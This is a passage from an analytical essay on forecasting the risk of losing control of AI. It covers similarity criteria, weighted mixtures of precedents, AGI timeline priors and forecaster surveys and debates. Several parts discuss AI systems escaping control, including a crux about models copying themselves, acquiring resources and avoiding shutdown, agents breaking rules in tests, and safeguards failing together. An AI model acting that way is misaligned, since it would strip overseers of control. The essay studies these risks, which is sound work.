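Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, apply similarity criteria to AI itself. Their system helps people assess a new AI product by recommending past incidents from a collection of 2,034. The first version compared products and incidents on the wording of their descriptions and on eight features, such as the type of technology, field of use and intended users. To weight these comparisons, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate how relevant the incident was to the product in 50,000 pairs. A match in the type of technology received the most weight.

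The researchers tested RiskLens against a simpler system that compared only the descriptions. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the simpler system recommended a dispute about the images used to train an art program. RiskLens recommended a case in which users of a chatbot could see other people's private conversations and account details. The wallet and the chatbot both hold personal data that other users might be able to access, even though the products look very different.

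In 246 comparisons across 50 products, GPT-4o judged the RiskLens recommendation more relevant 86 percent of the time. For products from the following twenty months, the figure was 85 percent, even though the share of products that GPT-4o classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1 to 18 percent. But GPT-4o had also supplied the original ratings, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens imitates GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the verdicts themselves and agreed with 86 percent.

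Twenty-one people with some experience of AI then used the system to assess a product. They said they would consider a wider range of risks and rely more on evidence afterwards, but the study had no control group. Their comments were more informative than their ratings. One participant pointed out that an incident involving data collected without consent wouldn't apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Others wanted to know which country's laws applied, who would be harmed, which safeguards were in place and how the harm would spread. Most of these questions were about whether the cause of the old failure is present in the new product.

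Tang and colleagues responded by adding 13 features, including the failure mechanism and existing safeguards. With the larger set, GPT-4o chose RiskLens in 91 percent of comparisons, up from 86 percent. But they had also changed the instructions for judging relevance, so the increase may not mean that the recommendations got better.

Deployment setting, field of use and type of technology have the highest new weights. Existing safeguards rank fourteenth out of 21, and the failure mechanism ranks only tenth, which is surprising because on a causal account it should matter most. But the weights describe how GPT-4o rates relevance and don't show which features make a failure happen again. Tang and colleagues also note that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

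Matching products and incidents by failure mechanism also runs into the extrapolator's circle, because the new product hasn't failed yet and GPT-4o has to predict from a description how it would fail. To test the criteria properly, researchers would need to record which products later failed and whether the recommended incidents had pointed to those failures. This would be feasible for privacy leaks and phishing emails because they happen often.

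### From strikes and railways to loss of control

Some of this advice applies to any subject. A forecaster can list several precedents before rating any of them, explain how each relates to the target, and choose a rule before seeing the forecast it produces. These steps take little effort and guard against faulty memory and wishful thinking, which presumably also affect forecasts about AI.

The experiments provide much less support for any particular criterion. They tested only new instances of familiar kinds of events, such as strikes and takeovers, and new buildings. None of the studies included a case that differed from every precedent in agency or speed, as some experts say AI will. Even though the telephone bid was a familiar kind of event, only 1 of the 12 structured forecasts of it was right.

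Green and Armstrong's rule also works only when one precedent is clearly closest. Among the five precedents scored earlier, the replacement of other human species and computer worms tie as the closest to a future AI with all five features, since each has three of them. The incumbents lost control in the first case and kept it in the second, so the rule gives two opposite forecasts.

Three of the five precedents ended with the incumbents still in control, so counting cases would predict that people keep control of AI. But adding up the features that each precedent shares with AI produces a tie, with a total of five for the cases in which the incumbents kept control and five for those in which they lost it. Green and Armstrong broke ties by choosing the outcome with the most support from the expert's other analogies.

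## Weighted mixtures of precedents

A *weighted mixture* averages the probabilities implied by all the precedents or reference classes, weighting each by its relevance. A forecaster who follows only the closest precedent ignores whatever the others could add, and has no way to choose when two are equally close.

### Many outside views

*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) proposed combining several reference classes as a way out of reference class tennis. Yudkowsky had complained that people who rely on a single class claim to know too much. For example, he didn't think anyone should be able to say that the next era of growth would have a doubling time of between a month and a year. Muehlhauser took this as a reason to use several classes, since relying on one leaves out the uncertainty about which to use. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside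 view", as a reminder that there are others.

His example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. He estimates how much he would enjoy a given place from online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food, weighting each by how well it usually predicts his enjoyment. Choosing the weights is easy for restaurants because he has eaten many meals and knows whether his friend's taste matches his own, but nobody has comparable experience with precedents for AI.

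Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, also recommends consulting several models, but his examples show how hard it is to list the classes. To predict how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live, one could start from the life expectancy of North Korean men (68) or from the ages at which his brother (46), father (70) and grandfather (82) died. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program, but Kim is its only member. Manheim concludes that every reference class comes from some model of the world. A demographer would think of life expectancy and a political scientist of how dictators fall, so averaging the estimates from their classes also means averaging their theories.

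The list of possible reference classes also has no clear limit. A commenter under Manheim's post points out that any set of companies could serve as a reference class for a stock. Ten companies form 1,023 possible classes, and the choice of which years to include adds more. In practice, forecasters give weights only to the few classes they happen to think of.

Another reply under the post argues that weights are better than nothing but not the right answer. Manheim had tried to predict the price of Tesla's stock, which stood at $1,800 after spending 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. No class of past prices was much help. But if stock prices move roughly at random from their current level, past prices are useful for estimating how far a price tends to move, and the exact choice of class matters much less. The forecaster needs a model to know what to take from each class.

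For AI, the model determines whether to average precedents at all, because averaging makes sense only when they are used to estimate the same probability. In the earlier invented example, the risk was 20 percent, the product of a 50 percent chance that governments fail to act well and a 40 percent chance that AI systems then escape control. A forecaster who treated the financial crisis and the conquests as rival precedents and averaged the two figures would get 45 percent.

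### Learning the weights from outcomes

Forecasters with enough past outcomes can calculate the weights instead of judging them. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, give the example of a patient who asks her doctor how likely an operation is to succeed. The doctor has records of earlier patients, but they differ from her in age, weight, blood pressure and much else. The economists propose counting every earlier patient, with more weight on those who resemble her:

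p = Σ s(i) y(i) / Σ s(i)

Here y(i) is 1 if the operation on patient i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s(i) is how similar that patient is to the new one. If s is the same for everybody, p is the ordinary success rate. If s is 1 for patients exactly like her and 0 for the rest, p is the success rate in the narrowest class, which may be empty. The formula also allows any weighting between these extremes, which softens the conflict between narrowness and reliability.

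As a measure of similarity they suggest s = e^(−d), where d is the distance between two cases:

d = √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + w₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …)

Each x is a feature of one case, x′ is the same feature of the other, and w is a weight for how much that feature matters. The result depends heavily on the weights. In this example, the five precedents scored earlier get 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, and the target is a future AI that has all five features. If every weight is 1, d is the square root of the number of features a precedent lacks. The table shows the estimated chance that people lose control, using invented weights.

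| Weights on the five features | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| All 0, so every precedent counts equally | 40% |
| All 1 | 44% |
| Agency 9, the rest 1 | 80% |
| Speed 9, the rest 1 | 15% |

Gilboa and colleagues accept that a formula like this may only replace the problem of choosing a probability with the problem of choosing a measure of similarity. They propose fitting the weights to the data. One predicts each past case's outcome from all the other cases and chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. A statistician can do this for the patient without relying on a doctor's judgment of which past patients resemble her.

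That method works well with thousands of patients, but with the five precedents it would put all the weight on agency, the one feature that matches their outcomes perfectly. As that weight grows, the errors shrink toward zero, and the forecast approaches 100 percent for an AI with agency and 0 percent for an AI without it. But the perfect match may be luck, as the earlier coin-flip comparison showed.

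The method has two other limits that matter for AI. First, it can't extend a trend. *Empirical Similarity*, an earlier paper by the same economists, describes five cases in which a variable x takes the values 1 to 5 and the outcome always equals x. Most people would predict 6 for a case with x = 6, but a weighted average of past outcomes can't exceed 5. If the danger rises with the capability gap, and AI's gap is larger than any in the past, a mixture of precedents may underestimate the danger whatever its weights.

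The formula also assumes that one case doesn't influence another. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can define an objective probability of another war in the Middle East, because governments learn military and political lessons from each war, which changes the chance of the next. Governments may likewise treat AI differently because of what they learned from nuclear weapons. In that case the nuclear precedent partly causes what happens with AI, so its outcome isn't just a sample of what might happen.

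### Weighting by known errors

A forecaster who knows how wrong each class tends to be can use that instead. Suppose class i has a rate r(i), which usually exceeds the true probability for the target by b(i), called the *bias*. After the forecaster subtracts the bias, some error remains, and its average square is the *variance*, v(i). *Inverse-variance weighting* gives each class a weight of 1/v(i), so the less accurate classes count for less:

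p = Σ [(r(i) − b(i)) / v(i)] / Σ [1 / v(i)]

The variance has two parts:

v(i) = m(i)² + r(i)(1 − r(i)) / (n(i) − 1)

The term m(i) is the typical mismatch between the class and the target, and n(i) is the number of cases. The last term is the ordinary sampling error.

Suppose a planner wants to estimate the chance that a new hospital will go far over budget. In this invented example, 30 percent of 40 earlier hospitals did. They were built under laxer rules, so the planner thinks their rate is 10 points too high, with a mismatch of 5 points either way. Of 400 public buildings of all kinds, 10 percent went far over budget, and the planner expects no bias but a mismatch of 10 points either way. The variances are about 0.008 for the hospitals and 0.010 for the public buildings. Weighting the adjusted rates of 20 and 10 percent by the inverse of their variances gives an estimate of about 16 percent.

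The hospitals get more weight even though there are only a tenth as many. Finding another ten thousand public buildings would hardly change this, because more cases reduce the sampling error but not the mismatch. Likewise, a class of past technologies can't get unlimited weight just by being large.

The planner can check the bias and the mismatch against hospitals that open later, but for AI, people disagree about both. To use the conquests in this formula, a forecaster has to say by how many points the conquests' rate overstates or understates the danger from AI, which requires already knowing roughly how dangerous AI is. The formula also gives no answer for a class with a single case, because n − 1 is then zero.

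### When no single model is right

A weight can also mean more than one thing. Someone who gives the conquests a weight of 0.6 may mean that there is a 60 percent chance that the conquests are the right guide and the other precedents are irrelevant, or that the arrival of AI will be partly like a conquest and partly like something else.

*Bayesian model averaging*, a standard statistical method, uses the first meaning. It assigns each model a probability of being the correct one, updates those probabilities according to how well each model predicted the data, and uses them as weights to average the models' predictions. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes it as "soft model selection". *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues) discusses why cruder methods often perform better in practice. One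 proposed explanation is that Bayesian model averaging allows for uncertainty about which model is correct but still assumes that exactly one of them is.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of this assumption. One model gives every building project a 20 percent chance of failing, another gives every project an 80 percent chance, and a forecaster starts out finding them equally plausible. Then 48 of 100 projects fail. That result is 256 times as likely under the 20 percent model, so that model gets 99.6 percent of the weight, and the forecaster predicts that about 20 percent of future projects will fail. If 52 had failed, the prediction would have been about 80 percent. A forecast based on the observed failure rate would be about 50 percent in both cases.

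*Bayesian model combination* tests blends of the models as well as each model alone. A blend with 53 percent of the weight on the lower model implies a failure rate of 48 percent, which matches the record, so the method gives more weight to blends near that one. Minka notes that combining models works because it adds hypotheses that were not on the original list. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post reports that in tests by Monteith and colleagues, combination did better than averaging and two popular but cruder methods. However, if one of the listed models is correct, combination takes longer to settle on it because it also tests every blend.

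Muehlhauser says he deliberately chose the word "combination" over "averaging". Both methods give the same first forecast about AI, because they start from the same weights and have no outcomes to learn from. They would diverge only once there was evidence, when averaging would move nearly all the weight to one precedent and combination might settle on a blend.

### A worked mixture

Suppose that three classes of precedents imply different chances of losing control of AI: 50 percent for conquests, 2 percent for earlier technologies and 10 percent for malware outbreaks. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, accept these figures but disagree about relevance. Ana gives the classes weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. All the numbers are invented. Their weighted averages are

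Ana: 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 32%

Ben: 0.1 × 50% + 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 9%.

If each had used only their favorite class, Ana would have said 50 percent and Ben 2 percent, a 25-fold difference. Their weighted estimates differ by a factor of 3.5. They are closer because both average the same three numbers, not because either has learned anything about AI.

The calculation does show that the disagreement over conquests matters most. Conquests supply nearly all of Ana's estimate and more than half of Ben's, even though Ben gives them only a tenth of the weight. Moving 0.1 of weight from technologies to conquests adds almost 5 points to the estimate, while moving it to malware adds less than 1. Ana and Ben should therefore spend their time on whether conquests are relevant, and not much on malware.

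Ana and Ben could instead average the logarithms of the odds, as many forecasters do, and convert the result back to a probability. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. This method gives 23 percent for Ana and 5 percent for Ben. If Ana uses the simple average and Ben uses log-odds, their estimates are 32 and 5 percent, nearly sevenfold apart, and part of that gap comes from the difference in averaging methods.

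The better rule depends on what the weights mean. If exactly one class is the right guide and Ana's weights are her probabilities for which one it is, the simple average follows from the rules of probability. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each class gives a rough measurement of the same underlying risk, and the measurements tend to be off by some factor. The log-odds average is also more sensitive to very low estimates. If the rate for technologies were 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, Ana's simple average would stay at 32 percent, but her log-odds average would fall from 23 percent to about 10. If the rate were zero, the log-odds average would be zero too, whatever the rates for the other classes. That is a serious drawback here, since many classes of precedents for AI contain two or three cases and no instance of the outcome.

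Splitting a class also changes the estimate. Suppose Ana gave her classes relevance scores of 6, 2 and 2, then replaces the first class with separate entries for Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, each with a score of 6 and a rate of 50 percent. Her estimate rises from 32 to 42 percent. If Ben splits technologies into steam, electricity and computing in the same way, his estimate falls from 9 to 5 percent. Her estimate is now about eight times his, although neither has added any independent evidence.

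The remedy is to count similar precedents as less than one each. If n precedents have equally large errors and any two of the errors have correlation c, together they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the three commanders are worth 1.15 precedents, and Ana's estimate rises only to 34 percent. But estimating the correlation takes many past forecasts from each precedent, so Ana would have to guess it. A simpler rule is to give the conquests one weight as a group and divide it among the three.

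Finally, Ana and Ben might reserve some weight for the possibility that AI is unlike any of these classes. This seems sensible, but they would also need a probability of losing control in that case, and no precedent can provide it. Suppose each reserves 30 percent. If both assume a 20 percent chance of losing control in that case, their overall estimates move closer together, to 29 and 12 percent. If Ana assumes 50 percent and Ben 1 percent, their estimates end up further apart than before, at 38 and 7 percent.

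| Method | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite class only | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Weighted average | 32% | 9% | 3.5 |
| Weighted average of log-odds | 23% | 5% | 4.8 |
| Weighted average, favorite class counted three times | 42% | 5% | 8.0 |
| 30% reserved, same guess for the remainder | 29% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 30% reserved, different guesses for the remainder | 38% | 7% | 5.6 |

### Adjusting the result

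Muehlhauser's second step is to adjust the mixture using an inside view. In his restaurant example, he has settled on a Thai place when someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of his outside views accounted for this, so he predicts that he won't enjoy the meal much and tries some Tabasco sauce instead. The adjustment is safe because he knows what the fruit does to his taste buds and how long it lasts.

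His other example is the speed of computer chips. For decades, chips carried out a single sequence of instructions ever faster, through several changes in technology. An outside view would have predicted that this trend would continue. But engineers could see that faster chips would soon use too much power and produce too much heat, and the trend broke down in 2004.

One commenter suspected hindsight, and another looked into the semiconductor industry's forecasts from the time. Forecasters had identified the physical obstacles well in advance and dated them quite accurately. But the second commenter found nobody who had predicted that the trend would break, only people who warned that it might. Reports from 2001 to 2005 listed chip speeds that turned out to be far too high, although the industry called these figures targets, not predictions. So the engineers understood the mechanism well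 but didn't fully adjust for it.

Forecasters can also adjust too confidently. A reply under *Multitudinous outside views* describes people who forecast deaths from COVID-19. Those who drew a simple trend knew it was crude and left a wide margin for error. Others built an epidemic model, ran it a hundred times and trusted the narrow range that came out. The model's assumptions stopped holding when schools reopened, or when people saw the case counts and stayed home.

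Forecasters can also count the same reason twice when the subject is AI. If Ana gave conquests a high weight because AI will have agency, she shouldn't raise her estimate again for that reason. Applying the same adjustment to both estimates doesn't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement. If new evidence doubles the odds for both, Ana's estimate rises from 32 to 49 percent and Ben's from 9 to 17, but the ratio between their odds stays the same.

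### Davidson's reference classes for AI

The most explicit use of several reference classes for AI was a forecast of when it would arrive, not whether it would do harm. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet developed AGI.

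He treated each year as a trial that might have produced AGI. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success that a reasonable person would have given the first year. In the simplest version of his model, if that probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after f years of failure is 1 / (N + f). With N = 300 and 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The chance of success over the sixteen years to 2036 is about 4 percent.

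The result depends mostly on N, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes:

| Reference class | What it implies for the first-trial probability | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
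| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson put relevance ahead of data quality. He trusted the conjectures least, although they had the best data, because proving a theorem doesn't seem much like building AGI. He trusted ambitious technologies most, even though his list of eleven examples contained successes and he had to allow for the failures it left out.

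The technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 served as a check on the method. If the same reasoning predicted that a great many of them would change the world within ten years, the reasoning would be flawed. People who propose similarity criteria for AI could run a similar check by counting how many past newcomers their criteria would have wrongly identified as about to take control.

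Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with a central value of 1/300, because he didn't find it useful to combine the four classes with a precise formula. He said that one could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his report, one reader rejected the idea of a first trial as useless. The reply was that most of the model's result comes from the first-trial probability and the classes behind it.

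Davidson did use numerical weights at a later stage. A trial was a year in one version of his model, and a certain increase in research effort or in computing power in others. His central estimate gave each version 30 percent of the initial weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He says he set these weights by intuition. The model then adjusted them according to how probable the lack of success so far was under each version. The result was an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 percent.

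The report is now mainly of historical interest. It deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, and there is much more of that evidence now than in 2021, including the rapid growth in METR's time horizons. Davidson's simplest model can't take this evidence into account. Five more years without AGI only lower its estimate of the chance of AGI in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. He intended his figure as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, which should by now count for much more.

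### One predictor for many classes

Computer scientists have found a way to avoid choosing among reference classes when there are enough outcomes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish predicting one case from predicting many, and use *multicalibration* to solve the second problem. A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the members is close to the share of members that had the outcome. It is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a list, even when the classes overlap.

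A larger insurer could do this for the smokers and marathon runners in the opening example. Suppose it has 10,000 customers aged fifty, of whom 2,000 smoke, 1,000 run marathons and 100 do both. As before, the ten-year death rate is 9 percent for smokers, 2.75 percent for nonsmokers and 2 percent for runners. The insurer starts by predicting 9 percent for each smoker and 2.75 percent for each nonsmoker. The average prediction for runners is then about 3.4 percent, which is too high, so the insurer lowers every runner's prediction by 1.4 percentage points. This reduces the average prediction for smokers to 8.9 percent, which is still close enough. A man who smokes and runs marathons gets a prediction of 7.6 percent.

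In general, the insurer keeps looking for a class on which the model is wrong and corrects the model there. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error. Since that error can't fall below zero, the process has to stop, and when it does, the model is consistent with every class on the list.

The insurer could have predicted 3 percent instead of 7.6 for people who both smoke and run, and its average predictions for smokers and for runners would still be within half a point of the true rates. Two models could therefore pass the same tests and disagree about these 100 people. But those people then form a new class, and the insurer can follow them and count how many die. At least one of the two predictions must be wrong, and correcting it makes that model more accurate. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step soon leaves two models that give nearly the same prediction for almost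 everyone.

Unlike in reference class tennis, each disagreement here shows the two sides where to look next. The amount of data required doesn't grow with the number of features that describe each case, so people could propose as many similarity criteria as they liked. In one example, getting two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of cases requires up to 34,000 outcomes. These outcomes have to come from the same population as the cases the models will predict.

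Roth and Tolbert say that none of this solves the problem for a single case. They also reject Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks can sometimes avoid it, because equally accurate networks often disagree about the same individual. There are no outcomes for large-scale loss of control over AI, and the historical precedents come from other populations. Ana and Ben disagree about one event, so they have no group of cases to follow to see whose weights were better.

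Researchers could use the method for smaller, more frequent events, such as an AI agent breaking a rule during a test. Two models of those events would have to converge as the results came in. Their agreement would be evidence about which features predict misbehavior in tests, but someone would still have to judge whether the same features matter when a much more capable system tries to take control.

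## Surveys and joint studies: where the disagreement goes

Ana and Ben are invented, but real forecasters have tried to resolve a much larger disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38 percent. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt with fewer people and more time.

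### Eight weeks of argument

The second study ran in April and May 2023. Its eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom the organizers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the first of these concerned participants.

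Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, tried to summarize that person's view, and looked for *cruxes*. A crux here is a question whose answer will be known soon, usually by 2030, and would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

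They estimated the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than loss of control, which people could survive. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
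| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
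| Year by which AI has displaced people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates of catastrophe barely moved, and some of the changes were unrelated to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a precedent, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates moved so little.

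Scholars who run experiments jointly with their opponents report more change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of these scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. These scholars could collect new data on their dispute, whereas the institute's forecasters mostly had to rely on each other's arguments.

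Both groups expected AI to outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking this century, so they agreed about much of the capability gap. Some skeptics added that a few important tasks would still require people and that robots would lag behind. The groups' views were also closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over centuries, so they disagreed partly about how soon it would come.

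### How much the best question explained

For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the same question would narrow the gap most. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It covers three of the five features: agency, replicability (by the system itself) and low dependence on people.

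The report illustrates the effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned):

| Estimate | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |

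If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will move further apart, because Yael will become more worried and Blake hardly will. If evaluators don't find them, Yael will become less worried and the gap will narrow. The second result is more likely, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap should shrink by roughly 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Nearly all of Blake and Yael's disagreement is about what to conclude from the test rather than how it will turn out. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5 percent chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and changed nothing else, Blake's estimate of catastrophe would still be 0.20 percent. If Blake kept the 15 percent chance but accepted Yael's view of what each result would mean, the estimate would rise to 21 percent.

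Part of this disagreement may still be about AI's features, because a system that lacks these abilities in 2030 could have them in 2050. But that can't explain why Blake gives only 0.22 percent if evaluators do find those abilities. Another skeptic, James, gave three reasons for staying calm: the systems might barely have the abilities, they might never use them to hurt anyone, and the discovery would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

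Other pairs differ more about the feature itself. Flint, a skeptic, gave a 1 percent chance that evaluators would find the abilities, while Riley, who was concerned, gave 55 percent. If Riley accepted Flint's figure, Riley's estimate of catastrophe would fall from 30 to 24 percent, closing about a fifth of the gap between their catastrophe estimates.

The participants could not settle their disagreement by deferring to experts, because they trusted different ones. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. That would greatly reassure the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

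All these answers are fragile. Participants twice considered how their views would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, this was among the findings that would most alarm the concerned group, but after about an hour their median answer was that it would make them less worried. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of the political response to AI.

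### Base rates and the burden of proof

The two groups started from different precedents. The skeptics relied on the history of technology and society, where large changes usually take a long time. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. Some of them thought AI would change the world so much that no base rate would help. One, under the alias Wesley, argued that different reference classes imply different starting estimates, and that this should at least make people doubt any extremely confident estimate.

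Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, so each thought the other had the burden of proof. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

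A concerned participant called Teshi named the two ways of reasoning *default-success* and *default-failure*. Under default-success, humanity perishes only if several things all go wrong, while under default-failure, it survives only if several things all go right. As an invented example, suppose four safeguards each have an independent 30 percent chance of failing. If disaster requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Two people who agree about every safeguard can therefore give estimates that differ almost a hundredfold.

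This disagreement is more useful than one over the burden of proof. People could ask of each safeguard whether another would still work if it failed. For example, an outside audit is a poor backup for a company's own safety tests if both look for the same warning signs. A precedent could help by showing which safeguards tend to fail together, even if its base rate is weak evidence about AI.

Wesley and Blake spent one of their calls on this without resolving it. Wesley said it would be foolish to conclude that a driver with a stuck accelerator will never crash just because it hasn't happened yet. Blake replied that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Wesley then asked what would happen if aliens far smarter than people arrived and wanted a different atmosphere. If the aliens would terrify Blake, Wesley said, the two of them could discuss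 how AI differs from aliens.

Blake doubted that current safeguards were enough and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how anyone with those doubts could put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless outcomes that nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why people would be fine in nearly all of them.

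Blake's low estimate depends on the answer to that question. The difficulty of causing extinction explains only part of it, since Blake gave just 1.5 percent for a catastrophe far short of extinction. Wesley's own answer was weaker. Wesley argued that hardly any random arrangement of the atoms in the universe would contain living people. But the future starts from a world with eight billion people who will try to stay alive, so random arrangements are a bad reference class for it.

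### Surveys since the joint study

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The two groups had often agreed about the near future, and their similar records give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-run danger.

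In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a later round about how much AI would speed up AI research. The institute noted that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

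By mid-2026 the experts and superforecasters had similar AGI timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

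These surveys follow a different and much larger panel, so they can't show whether the 22 participants from 2023 have changed their minds. The institute had also picked the 2023 skeptics for their low estimates, so other superforecasters may be less skeptical. Still, the results give reason not to infer agreement about danger from agreement about dates. In 2023 both groups expected very capable AI this century, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

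### Normal technology and AI 2027

Another long-running dispute is between Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, and the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The two sides debated in public and then looked for points of agreement. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*.

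Narayanan and Kapoor choose electricity, the internet and industrialization as precedents because they expect slow adoption and lasting human control. They think that even if AI eventually automated most thinking, as machines automated most physical labor, people would still have the job of controlling it.

The *AI 2027* team accepts much of this for now, agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrives. Strong AGI means systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. So both sides think the familiar precedents fit AI today but disagree about when they will stop fitting.

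Their views of later systems differ on four of the five features:

| Feature | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | AI mostly remains a tool that people direct | Strong AGI works on its own |
| Capability gap | People still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years | AI matches the best people at nearly everything, probably within a decade, and then surpasses them |
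| Replicability | Not a point of dispute | Not a point of dispute |
| Speed | Learning from the real world and slow adoption limit the pace | Progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research |
| Dependence on human cooperation | People keep control by several means, of which aligning AI with their values is only one | Other controls fail as AI becomes superhuman, so alignment is essential |

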